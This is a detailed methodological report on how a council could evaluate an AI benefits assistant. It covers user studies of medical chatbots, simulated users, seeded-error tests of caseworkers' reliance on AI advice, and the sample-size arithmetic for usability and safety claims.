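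Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about people who fall ill in everyday life, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache. They revised each one until they agreed on the best course of action, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who didn't know the intended answers, listed the conditions each scenario might indicate. As in the related task, the scenarios included irrelevant details. After three small pilots, the researchers reworded the instructions and changed the text to address the participant as "you".

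The study recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and randomly assigned each to one of four groups. Three groups used a chatbot based on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, without being told which. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, which for most was a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service's. Each person worked through up to two scenarios, choosing a course of action and naming the medical conditions that informed the choice. The study continued until each group had supplied 600 responses.

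The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models. On average, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right course about as often as the people using the models, but its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high. In all four groups, people tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

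The figures of 94.9% and 34.5% probably exaggerate the gap. An answer counted as correct if any condition on it matched the doctors' list. Participants named only 1.33 conditions on average, and a model that lists more conditions has more chances of a match. The choice of action is a fairer comparison because everyone had to pick one of five options. The gap there was smaller, and for Llama 3 it could have been due to chance. But this doesn't change the finding that the control group, which had no chatbot, did at least as well as the participants who used one.

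To find out where the right answers went, Bean and colleagues searched the conversations for conditions that the models had mentioned.

| Model | Named a relevant condition when given the full scenario | Mentioned one in conversation with a participant | Participants who named one at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | Below 34.5% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | Below 34.5% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | Below 34.5% |

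With GPT-4o, the score fell by 29 percentage points before the model had mentioned any relevant condition, and by at least another 31 between the conversation and the participant's final answer. With Command R+, the first drop was smaller and the second larger.

The researchers then read 30 transcripts closely. In 16 of them, the participant's first message gave only part of the necessary information, and only 7 of those participants mentioned further symptoms later. One person with the gallstones scenario never told the chatbot where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. The models also made mistakes. One gave a participant in the UK a partial US phone number and Australia's emergency number in the same conversation.

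In the most extreme pair of conversations, two people described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, all signs of the brain bleed the scenario was based on. GPT-4o told the first to lie down in a dark room and the second to seek emergency care. Only the second had mentioned that the headache came on suddenly. A sudden onset is an important symptom, so the model had some reason to treat the messages differently, but a doctor would have asked the first person about it.

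Participants also had trouble choosing among the suggestions. The models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants' final lists were only slightly more accurate, with 38.7% of the conditions correct. One participant explained a choice by saying "the AI seemed pretty confident". Others coped better. Some steered the chatbot away from a mistake, and one seems to have withheld information on purpose to test its suggestions.

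Testing the models on exam questions would have done little to predict these failures. The researchers gave the models 236 questions about the same conditions from a medical licensing benchmark. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions about a condition while fewer than 20% of its users got the matching scenario right.

The council can do the same subtraction with the sister task. Suppose the assistant gives the right next step in 96% of runs when it receives the whole task sheet and in 78% of conversations with tenants, and 70% of tenants write that step down (all figures invented). The assistant misses its 85% threshold. Most of the loss (18 of 26 points) occurs before the assistant gives the right advice, so the provider should first make it ask who lives in the home. Clearer wording of the answer could recover at most the other 8 points.

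### Whether newer models close the gap

Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, and developers have since replaced all three models with much stronger ones. The researchers expected newer models to do better on medical benchmarks but didn't know whether people using them would benefit. Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with current models and published the results.

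The closest thing to a repeat is *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, a larger trial that Huazhong University of Science and Technology ran from April to July 2025. According to the trial directory ClinicalTrials.Veeva, 6,360 people read a short medical case, made a first guess, then revised it with help from either a DeepSeek chatbot or a search engine. Recording the first guess is a useful addition because it separates what the tool contributed from what people already knew. The university doesn't appear to have published the results.

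A smaller trial found a large benefit. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, students with a language model got 77.5% of diagnoses right, compared with 32.4% for students without one. Most of the 68 students were several years into a medical degree. They would know which symptoms to report and which suggestions to discard, both of which the public in the UK study found hard. Similarly, the council's caseworkers may get good advice from an assistant that confuses tenants.

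Other work on newer systems doesn't test them with real users. The University of Nebraska Medical Center's *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* summarises a test in which the health chatbot that OpenAI launched in January 2026 advised too little urgency in 52% of emergencies. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) argues that such figures depend partly on whether the tester writes an exam-style prompt or a message like one a patient would send. That may be right, but without real users, neither study can show whether the gap between models and users has narrowed.

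A chatbot that asks better questions might narrow the gap. In *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025), people brought their own health questions to two chatbots and preferred the one that asked for context to one that rarely did. But people can prefer a chatbot that isn't more accurate, and better questions wouldn't help when people receive an answer and then fail to use it. The council shouldn't take 34.5% as a forecast for its own assistant. It also shouldn't assume that a newer model has solved the problem before it has tested the assistant with tenants.

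### Simulated users

Recruiting a few hundred tenants takes weeks, and the provider may change the model several times a year. Many AI developers therefore have a second language model play the user. They give it a scenario and tell it to stay in character. It then exchanges messages with the product until it has finished the task, and a program or another model scores the result. The method is cheap and fast, so developers can repeat it after every update.

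Bean and colleagues tried this with their own scenarios. They told GPT-4o to play a patient without medical knowledge and ran 300 conversations with the same three chatbots. The simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases and chose the right course of action in 57.3%, well above the real participants on both. Their choices were also far more uniform. For 26 of the 30 combinations of chatbot and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right course or none did. Scenarios that were hard for simulated patients were only slightly more likely to be hard for people, and there was no relationship for naming conditions.

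Later studies with other tasks and stronger models found similar problems. Zhou and colleagues compared 451 participants with 31 simulators on the same 165 customer-service tasks, using GPT-5.2 as the agent. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulated users. People got annoyed, and 29.0% of their messages were short and 15.3% were polite. When GPT-4o played the customer, 1.0% of its messages were short and 49.0% were polite. Simulated customers also tended to give their name, email address and order number at once, so the agent didn't have to ask for them.

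More capable models were not reliably better at imitating people. Four models specially trained to imitate users or people erred in the opposite direction. Agents succeeded less often with them than with real people, probably because these models had trouble following the task. In a small experiment, the researchers gave one simulator a description of how real customers behave. Some of its behaviours became more realistic, but its overall resemblance to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

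The choice of simulator alone can change a result. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) changed only the model that played the customer, and the agent's success rate ranged from 67.0% to 75.9%. They then chose 18 tasks, spread evenly from those the agent always failed with simulated users to those it always completed, so its average success rate with simulated users was 50%. With participants in the United States, the average was 45.2%, which looks close.

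But that average combines groups with very different results. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% of the time with speakers of African American Vernacular English. Within the second group, it did worst with people aged 55 and over, at 33.4%. The simulated success rate was almost the same as the first group's but about 11 points higher than the second's. The simulation was also unreliable for individual tasks. People succeeded 30.8% of the time on the tasks where simulated users had always failed, though some of that difference may be due to chance, since Seshadri and colleagues had graded each task on only five simulated runs.

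For the benefits assistant, this is a reason not to rely on simulated tenants when testing the separate threshold for people who write in a second language. Telling the simulator to make spelling mistakes won't fix the problem, because tenants also differ in what they think to mention. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) compares the whole range of behaviour in real and simulated users. That comparison is a better check on a simulator than whether its average message looks human.

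Simulated users are still useful for finding faults. If the assistant fails with a simulated tenant who states every fact clearly, it will probably fail with real ones too. The council could run several hundred simulated conversations after each update and investigate any task where results suddenly drop. Zhou and colleagues similarly recommend that developers compare systems broadly with simulators and then have people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks. Only results from people should count towards the 85%.

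### What a short session leaves out

Participants in a test have little at stake. Those in the UK medical study each received £2.25, and none of them had the headache described in the scenario. Bean and colleagues acknowledge that their scenarios left out the urgency and stress of real illness. *Is That Clear?* offered participants an extra £0.20 for careful answers, then paid it to everyone who finished and passed the attention checks. A bonus like this may stop people from clicking through without reading, but it doesn't put them in the position of a tenant who could lose her flat. Worry might make her check the answer twice, or it might make her stop reading at the first reassuring sentence.

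One remedy is to invite people who have a real question, but then nobody knows the right answer beforehand. *SymptomAI* (2026), a study in which an AI system interviewed people about their own symptoms, dealt with this by comparing the system's suggestions with the diagnoses participants reported getting from a health professional. The council could have a benefits officer work out each tenant's correct next step straight after the session, which would also ensure that nobody left with bad advice.

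Sessions are also short, so they can miss changes in how people use a chatbot over time. A caseworker who checks every answer during a one-hour test may stop checking after a month in which the assistant has nearly always been right. *More than Decision Support* (2026) followed patients through diaries and found that they used chatbots for different purposes as their treatment went on, from working out what was wrong to comparing surgical options. Longer tests are possible but expensive. Few councils could pay for one like *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), in which novices worked on five laboratory tasks, with or without language models, in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks.

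Some harm appears only long after the test. A tenant who wrongly decides that her sister's arrival doesn't affect her benefit scores 0 on the test task within ten minutes. In real life she would keep being overpaid, and if the council noticed after 30 weeks at £18 a week, it could ask her to repay £540 (invented figures). Testers can count how many people reach the wrong conclusion, but they can't tell how many would find out in time, perhaps from a neighbour or the council's next letter.

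## Measuring whether users follow wrong advice and reject right advice

Two of the council's four claims concern its caseworkers, who are supposed to reject at least 90% of wrong eligibility advice and follow at least 95% of right advice. An ordinary usability test contains too little wrong advice to check the first claim. If 5% of the assistant's advice is wrong, a caseworker who judges 20 cases in a session will see about one wrong answer. The assessor therefore plants wrong advice, known as seeded errors, among the test cases.

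### The procedure

1. Choose the cases. Closed claims are a good source, once someone has changed the details that could identify the claimant. As with the usability tasks, two benefits officers have to agree on the right answer. The cases should range from easy to hard.
2. Prepare right and wrong advice for each case. The best seeded errors are mistakes that an AI system has really made. Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs in social services*, put benefits questions to two language models many times, using the instructions of a real chatbot for caseworkers. Experts on benefit errors then helped to pick the most plausible wrong answer to each question. The team ended up with wrong answers to only 35 of its 89 questions, and most of those were hard.
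3. Assign the advice at random. Each case should carry right advice for some caseworkers and wrong advice for others. Otherwise the assessor can't tell whether people failed because of the advice or because the case was difficult. The assessor saves all the advice beforehand, so that an update to the model can't change it.
4. Let the caseworker decide alone. She reads the claim and records whether the claimant is eligible and how sure she is.
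5. Show the advice. It should appear in the usual panel, with the usual buttons, and she should work at her normal pace. *Stuck on Suggestions*, a 2026 study of pathologists who judged samples alone and then with AI, found that they leaned more on the advice under time pressure.
6. Let her decide again. She can keep her first answer or change it. She gets no feedback until the whole session is over, because feedback would teach her how often the advice is wrong.

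### The two reliance ratios

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, took this sequence from older research on how people use advice from other people. They count only cases where the user's first answer differs from the advice. When the two agree and a caseworker keeps her answer, the record doesn't show whether she trusted the assistant or ignored it.

The remaining cases give two ratios:

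relative AI reliance = cases where the user began wrong, the advice was right and the user switched to it ÷ all cases where the user began wrong and the advice was right

relative self-reliance = cases where the user began right, the advice was wrong and the user held firm ÷ all cases where the user began right and the advice was wrong

Someone who always follows the assistant scores 1 on AI reliance and 0 on self-reliance. Someone who always ignores it scores 0 and 1.

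Researchers have not settled on these ratios. The review *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) describes three main ways to measure appropriate reliance and finds limited research on whether they are valid across fields. Asking people how much they rely on a system cannot replace measuring their behaviour, since their answers correlated only moderately with it (0.425) in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026).

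### A worked example

Suppose 20 caseworkers judge 10 cases each, which makes 200 decisions. The advice is right in 140 of them and wrong in 60. (All figures are invented.)

| Advice | First answer | Decisions | After seeing the advice | Right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 90 | No change | 90 |
| Right | Wrong | 50 | 40 switch, 10 don't | 40 |
| Wrong | Right | 40 | 22 hold firm, 18 switch | 22 |
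| Wrong | Wrong | 20 | No change | 0 |

Relative AI reliance is 40 ÷ 50, or 0.80. Relative self-reliance is 22 ÷ 40, or 0.55.

The caseworkers were right in 130 of 200 decisions (65%) on their own, and the advice was right in 70%. With the advice, the caseworkers were right in 152 (76%), so the provider could truthfully report that the assistant raised their accuracy by 11 percentage points and that caseworkers using it did better than either alone. This would even count as appropriate reliance under Schemmer and colleagues' definition, which requires only that the person and the AI together do better than each does separately.

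With ideal reliance, the caseworkers would have accepted all the right advice and kept all their own right answers. That would have given 90 + 50 + 40 = 180 right decisions, or 90%. They missed 10 of these by refusing right advice and 18 by giving up a right answer for a wrong one. The net gain of 22 right decisions is the 40 corrected minus the 18 spoiled. Those 18 claimants would have got the right decision without the assistant.

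The council's own claims use a simpler count, which includes the cases where the caseworker and the assistant agreed from the start. There are only two possible answers, so a caseworker who began wrong on a case with wrong advice had the same answer as the assistant. By this count, caseworkers rejected 22 of 60 pieces of wrong advice (37%, against a threshold of 90%) and followed 130 of 140 pieces of right advice (93%, against 95%), so neither claim holds. The ratios help the council find a remedy. In 20 of the 38 wrong decisions that matched wrong advice, the caseworker began with the wrong answer, which suggests a need for training. In the other 18, the caseworker began with the right answer, so the council should look at how the assistant presents its advice.

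The 200 decisions come from only 20 people, so they are weaker evidence than 200 decisions from 200 people would be.

### What happens when professionals get faulty advice

The experiment by Gosciak and colleagues resembles the council's case. They recruited 125 caseworkers from Los Angeles non-profits who help people claim food assistance. Each answered 45 multiple-choice questions about the rules. A control group of 31 got no advice, and the other 94 saw chatbot suggestions that were right between 53% and 100% of the time, depending on the group.

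The control group got 49% of the questions right, and caseworkers with the best chatbots got 76%. The damage from wrong advice shows up in the 35 questions for which the researchers had a wrong suggestion:

| Difficulty | Right without advice | Right after right advice | Right after wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 75% | 85% | 30% |
| Medium | 54% | 79% | 22% |
| Hard | 22% | 68% | 13% |

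Wrong advice reduced caseworkers' accuracy most on the easy questions, which most of them could have answered without help. Only four questions were easy, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain.

The caseworkers also followed good advice too rarely. Those with chatbots that were right at least 96% of the time averaged 76%, although they could have scored at least 96% by copying the chatbot's answers. Their estimates of the chatbot's accuracy barely correlated with its real accuracy (0.04), and they reported following about 70% of suggestions. The council's caseworkers may do better, because they specialise in one benefit and can look up the rules. The Los Angeles caseworkers cover many programmes, and the researchers had asked them not to use other tools.

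Training in AI doesn't remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan with 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour AI course, which included critical evaluation of AI output. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half the doctors, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. These doctors scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those whose recommendations had no planted errors. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of participants chose to consult ChatGPT. Making consultation optional is realistic, but the score doesn't distinguish doctors who resisted a wrong recommendation from those who never looked at it.

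Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, did record first answers. They asked 46 doctors who treat skin conditions to answer 16 questions each, then showed them the answer of an AI system called CORA with its sources. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Relative AI reliance was 64.3% and relative self-reliance 64.6%. Doctors corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones. Wrong advice can account for only 17 of those 23, since doctors kept their answer in 31 of the 48 cases where they began right and CORA was wrong. In the other 6, they seem to have dropped a right answer that CORA agreed with. An assessor therefore shouldn't assume, as the worked example does, that users never change an answer the advice agrees with.

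Expertise gives some protection. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an older study of 27 radiologists in which wrong suggestions cut the share of mammograms that inexperienced readers rated correctly from 79.7% to 19.8%. For very experienced readers, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors who saw a wrong AI label on a teaching question got it wrong 66% of the time, and workers from an online panel did so about 76% of the time. The council should therefore test its own caseworkers, including some new ones, rather than recruit substitutes online.

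### Whether explanations help

Early studies had mixed results on whether explaining a system's reasons helps people spot wrong advice, as designers often hope. Schemmer and colleagues asked 200 people to judge whether hotel reviews were fake, with advice from an AI system. Highlighting the words that had influenced the AI raised relative AI reliance from 30% to 39% and left relative self-reliance about the same (72% and 69%). In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples raised AI reliance but lowered self-reliance, so people accepted more right advice and more wrong advice.

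Newer work has not found a general benefit either. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), written explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. The gain came from cases where the advice was right. People overrode wrong advice 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without, a difference that could be due to chance.

Sources can make wrong advice more persuasive. In Chanda and colleagues' study, when doctors thought that at least one citation supported CORA's answer, they switched to right advice in 93 of 121 cases, compared with 17 of 50 when they saw no support. But they kept their own answer when the advice was wrong in only 8 of 23 cases, compared with 23 of 25 when they saw no support. These numbers are small, and the researchers did not vary the citations at random, so a doctor who already found CORA's answer convincing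 may have been more willing to see support for it in the source.

Explanations seem to reduce over-reliance only when checking the advice takes less effort than solving the problem. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies with 731 participants that found this. This finding affects the expert reviewers' proposed fix for the benefits assistant, which was to show the rule and the figures behind each result. A caseworker can compare an income figure with the claim in seconds. Working out whether a quoted regulation applies may take as long as deciding the case herself, so the income figure will probably help more. The council can check this by running the test with both versions of the panel.

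### Whether forced pauses and warnings help

Another approach is to make people think before they can accept the advice. Such measures, called cognitive forcing functions, include delaying the advice or requiring the user to answer a question first. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) found that they reduced over-reliance more than explanations did, but mainly among people who enjoy demanding mental work.

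Later tests have been less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* cites an experiment with 373 participants on predicting violence by psychiatric patients, in which three forcing measures failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed AI-written plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained planted errors. Some participants first had to answer questions about the plan's assumptions, some about what would happen if a step changed, some about both, and some about neither.

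People who got the questions about assumptions accepted faulty drafts less often than people who got the what-if questions, but no group differed significantly from the one that got no questions. The abstract therefore overstates the results when it says that the questions about assumptions "most effectively reduced overreliance". In an adjusted analysis, the assumptions group even gave less accurate feedback than the group without questions, which contradicts the paper's raw averages. Participants rated the what-if questions as more helpful, although the group that got them had the highest over-reliance.

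A warning on doubtful cases may work better than a pause on every case. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 doctors trained in AI six cases with ChatGPT's recommendations, three of which contained planted errors. Half the doctors also saw ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a traffic light, based on three other language models' ratings. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others, though the true difference could be anywhere from 1.4 to 13.9 points.

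The trial can't separate the effects of the traffic light and the benchmark figure. The method also depends on the other models detecting the mistake. They may detect an error that a researcher inserted more easily than one that language models tend to share, such as a common misreading of a benefit rule. The council should test a warning like this on the assistant's own past mistakes, and check that caseworkers don't start to reject right advice that gets an amber light.

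### Errors that are too frequent or too obvious

The two trials with AI-trained doctors had planted errors in half the cases, and the worked example has wrong advice in 30%, but the assistant's real error rate is 5%. People who keep running into mistakes are likely to become suspicious, so tests like these may make them look more careful than they are at work.

The mix of right and wrong advice in the test also distorts overall accuracy, but the assessor can correct for that. In the worked example, caseworkers were right in 130 of 140 cases with right advice and 22 of 60 with wrong advice. If they reacted the same way when only 5% of the advice was wrong, their accuracy would be 0.95 × 130/140 + 0.05 × 22/60, or about 90%, while the advice alone would be right 95% of the time. Caseworkers would therefore be less accurate than the advice in the office, even though they were more accurate than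 it in the test.

Keeping errors as rare as they are in real life makes the test long. At one error in 20 cases, each caseworker would have to judge 200 cases to see ten errors. A compromise is to start with a run of right advice, as the mammography study did with its first 10 images, and spread the remaining cases over several weeks.

Wording can also reveal which answers are seeded errors. An assessor can check for this by showing the advice, without the claims, to a few officers who aren't taking part. If they can pick out the wrong answers, the assessor should replace those answers.

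### Deciding first changes behaviour

*Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (2024) notes that asking people to decide before they see the advice is itself a forcing measure, meaning a step that makes them think for themselves. The test therefore includes a possible remedy for overreliance that the live product lacks, because in the office the assistant's panel is already on the screen when the caseworker starts to think about eligibility.

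This probably makes over-reliance look smaller than it is. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people who were more confident in their first answer were less likely to adopt the AI's answer, whether or not the AI was right. *First Impressions* (2026) found that AI summaries of product reviews swayed readers more when they came before the reviews than when they came after. The order may matter less to trained professionals. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a trial in which AI improved doctors' diagnoses whether it gave the first or the second opinion, but the trial result is about overall performance, so reliance could still have differed between the two.

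To fix this, the council could add comparison groups, randomly assigning 20 caseworkers to decide before seeing the advice, 20 to see it from the start and 20 to decide twice without advice. The group that sees the advice from the start would show how often wrong advice leads to wrong decisions in normal use. The group without advice would show how many people correct themselves simply because they get a second look, which Chanda and colleagues could not separate from the effect of CORA. Groups of 20 will reveal only large differences. If the caseworkers who decide first make far fewer mistakes, the council could build that step into the live product.

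### Tasks with no single right answer

Both ratios apply only to tasks with a clearly right answer. Some of a caseworker's tasks don't have one, such as writing a letter to explain a decision or judging whether a tenant's hardship justifies extra help.

*Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) proposes measuring how similar a person's text is to the AI's. This shows the AI's influence, but a caseworker who copies a good letter has done nothing wrong. It is more useful for the assessor to plant checkable errors in a draft letter, such as a wrong date or amount, and count how many remain in the version the caseworker would send.

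Advice on judgement calls is harder to score as right or wrong. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) examines how people choose among AI advisers whose decisions and values match their own to different degrees. This can show which advisers people prefer, but not whether anyone chose badly. For hardship cases, several experienced officers could agree on a range of acceptable decisions, and the assessor would count advice as wrong only if it fell outside that range. The result would depend on which officers the council asked.

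### Rules for planting errors

A test with seeded errors involves some deception, so an ethics committee, or at least someone independent of the project, should approve it first. Chanda and colleagues had ethics approval and written consent, told participants that they could withdraw, and stored names separately from answers. They did not reveal in their invitations that some of CORA's answers were wrong. The council can be more open by stating in its consent form that some of the advice may be wrong, as in everyday use, and that the assessor will explain the details afterwards. The council needn't reveal how many errors there are or where.

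Seeded errors must never reach a real claim, so the test should run on a separate copy of the system with no link to payments or letters.

Caseworkers may find it hard to refuse when their employer asks them to take part. Managers shouldn't learn who declined or how any individual scored, and the results shouldn't count in anyone's appraisal.

The assessor should tell participants about the errors on the same day, before they return to real claims. Otherwise, a caseworker who left the test believing a false rule about self-employed income could apply it to a real tenant the next morning. Each caseworker should see which advice was wrong, the right answer and the rule behind it, and should then be able to withdraw her data. The doctors in Chanda and colleagues' study never learned which recommendations were correct. The assessor should also ask participants not to discuss the cases with colleagues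 until everyone has finished.

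## How many reviewers, participants and repeated runs are enough

Ten tenants may be enough to find a confusing button in the benefits assistant, but they are far too few to show that 85% of tenants leave knowing the correct next step. Lewis and Sauro's *Sample Sizes for Usability Studies* distinguishes studies that look for problems, estimate a value or compare two things. The council also has to show that serious harm is rare, which takes a larger sample than any of these.

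### The discovery formula

Suppose each participant has a chance p of running into a particular fault. The chance that one participant misses it is 1 − p. If participants don't influence each other, the chance that all n of them miss it is (1 − p)^n, so the chance that at least one runs into it is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

The advice that five users are enough comes from this formula. Nielsen and Landauer (1993), in *A Mathematical Model of the Finding of Usability Problems*, fitted it to 11 studies and found an average p of 0.31. With five participants, P is 1 − 0.69^5, or 84%. Nielsen (2000), in *Why You Only Need to Test with 5 Users*, rounded this to 85% and called testing beyond the fifth user a waste of time.

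Five participants have only a 23% chance of revealing a rarer fault, one that affects 5% of users, and the council would need 37 to reach 85%. Faults in an AI product can easily be this rare, because a user has to ask the relevant question and the system has to get it wrong that time. Suppose half of tenants would ask about someone moving in, and the assistant answers wrongly one time in ten (invented figures). Then p is 0.5 × 0.1, or 0.05.

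The average of 0.31 also covers very different products, with p ranging from 0.12 to 0.58 across the 11 studies. The lowest value came from a test of office software with 15 users, in which 76 of the 145 problems affected only one user each. At 0.12, five participants would find 47% of the problems.

Faults within one product also differ in how many users they affect. Suppose ten faults each affect 57% of users and ten others each affect 5%. The average is still 31%, but five participants would find about 99% of the common faults and 23% of the rare ones, or 61% overall. MeasuringU's *Will Five Users Really Find 85% Of All Usability Problems?* therefore limits the 85% claim to problems that affect at least 31% of users on the tasks in the test.

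The share of problems found also depends on who happens to be tested. Faulkner (2003), in *Beyond the five-user assumption*, tested 60 people and then drew random groups from them. Some groups of five found 99% of the problems, while others found only 55%. The worst group of ten found 80%, and the worst group of 20 found 95%.

Nielsen's defence is that testing should continue in rounds. He accepts that finding all the problems takes at least 15 users, but would split them into three tests of five and repair the design after each. The next test can then show whether a repair failed or introduced a new fault. This is good advice for improving a product, especially one whose model changes several times a year, but the tests can still miss rare faults. Even if nothing changed between rounds, testing 15 participants would have only a 54% chance of revealing a fault that affects 5% of users, according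 to MeasuringU's table of discovery rates. A third round without new problems is therefore weak evidence that the assistant is ready to launch.

Nielsen also makes an exception for products with very different groups of users, and recommends three or four people from each if there are two groups. The council should count caseworkers and the public separately.

### How many reviewers

The same formula works for expert reviews if p is the chance that one reviewer reports a given problem, which depends heavily on the reviewer's expertise. For a telephone banking system, Nielsen and Landauer report a p of 0.21 for non-specialists, 0.38 for usability specialists and 0.58 for usability specialists who also knew that kind of interface. To find 85% of the problems, a team would need about eight non-specialists, four usability specialists or three people with both kinds of expertise.

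The formula also fits the results from freelance experts who inspected two phone apps. Each expert found about 18% of the problems on average, so the formula predicts 63% for five experts, close to the 57% and 63% they found.

But the calculation treats reviewers as interchangeable, and the council's four reviewers know different things. Only the benefits officer noticed that the assistant had used last year's income. Five more interface specialists might all have missed that error, so the council should first cover the different kinds of knowledge, then add more reviewers.

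### The rule of three

Suppose reviewers check 300 conversations with the assistant and find no harmful answer. The true failure rate, q, could still be above zero. The chance of n clean conversations in a row is (1 − q)^n, and the 95% upper bound is the value of q that brings this chance down to 5%:

(1 − q)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − q) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When q is small, ln(1 − q) is close to −q, so q ≈ 3/n.

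If 300 conversations are all clean, the upper bound on the rate of bad conversations is 1%. At 40,000 conversations a month (an invented figure), the assistant could still have up to 400 bad ones.

The rule is well known in medicine. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommends it to surgeons who might otherwise call an operation safe because nothing has gone wrong yet. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises using it for samples above 30 and asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm. If the council's reviewers recognise only half of the harmful answers, the bound after 300 conversations in which they found no harm doubles to 2%, or 800 conversations a month.

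The conversations must also be a random sample of the ones the council cares about. Three hundred runs of a question about opening hours would not show how well the product advises self-employed tenants.

The council claims that harm occurs in at most 1 in 10,000 conversations. To support that claim at this level of confidence, it would need 30,000 conversations with no harm. If one conversation were harmful, the 3 in the rule would become about 4.7, and the council would need about 47,000 conversations. No usability test is that large, so the evidence has to come from the live service.

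An upper bound is a poor forecast, however. Winkler, Smith and Fryback warn in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that a cautious bound can backfire when people use it in later calculations. They prefer to include whatever is already known about the risk. A council that used the bound to hire staff for correcting 400 bad conversations a month might find only 20. Prior knowledge could improve that forecast, but much of it would come from the provider, which wants to sell the product. The council should publish the simple bound next to any estimate that relies on the provider's figures.

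### Repeated runs

Two tenants in the same position should get the same advice, so the assistant has to be right every time someone asks. If it answers a question correctly 97% of the time and the runs are independent, the chance that it is right five times in a row is 0.97^5, or about 86%.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured consistency on tasks that are easy for people, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The test has 544 prompts in 136 families of four similar prompts. The five best of 18 models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. When they had to answer all four prompts in a family correctly four times each, they averaged 86%.

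This figure matches the one for five runs by coincidence. A family requires 16 correct answers, and if the runs were independent, a model that was right 97% of the time would get all 16 right in only 61% of cases. The models did better because their failures were concentrated in certain prompts. GPT-6.2 Astra, the best of them, was right on a single try 97.8% of the time and right on four tries in a row at the same prompt 97.5% of the time. With independent runs, the second figure would have been about 91%.

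Rewording a prompt made more difference than repeating it. Among the 12 best models, failure on one prompt only weakly predicted failure on the others in its family, with correlations of 0.09 to 0.20. The council will therefore learn more by asking a question in five different ways than by repeating the same wording five times.

These scores are probably worse than the models' everyday performance, because Kelly and colleagues kept only prompts that at least one model had failed. Images also caused most of the failures. On text-only families, the nine best models scored 83% to 97%, which is a closer comparison for the benefits assistant.

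Real runs can fail together because some questions are harder than others, or because a shared cause spoils many answers at once. For example, if someone loads last year's rates into the assistant, every tenant who asks about rates will get a wrong answer. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) sorts tasks into those a system always, sometimes or never solves, which would help the provider plan repairs. A question the assistant always gets wrong may point to an error in its source material, while one it sometimes gets wrong may need clearer instructions.

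A few runs per prompt can be enough to measure the overall failure rate accurately but still miss many prompts that sometimes fail. In *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, Broadwater and Broadwater (2026) gave a small language model 5,694 prompts designed to test its safety. The share of unsafe responses was 7.50% with 5 runs per prompt and 7.54% with 150, but the number of prompts that produced at least one unsafe response rose from 771 to 1,554. Of the prompts with no failure in the first 5 runs, 16% failed at least once in the longer test. Some of these failures may not be real, because the automated judge that labelled the responses agreed with a human on only 80% of a sample, and one false alarm in 150 runs is enough to count a prompt as failing.

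The council can't run every question 150 times and have a benefits officer read the answers. Broadwater and Broadwater found that prompts similar to ones that had already failed were more likely to fail later. The council could run each question 5 times, then choose some of the clean ones for 60 more runs, starting with those that resemble known failures or could cost a tenant money. Sixty clean runs would put the upper bound for that question at 5%. Five clean runs leave it at 45%. (The rule of three is too rough for so few runs, so this figure comes from the full equation.)

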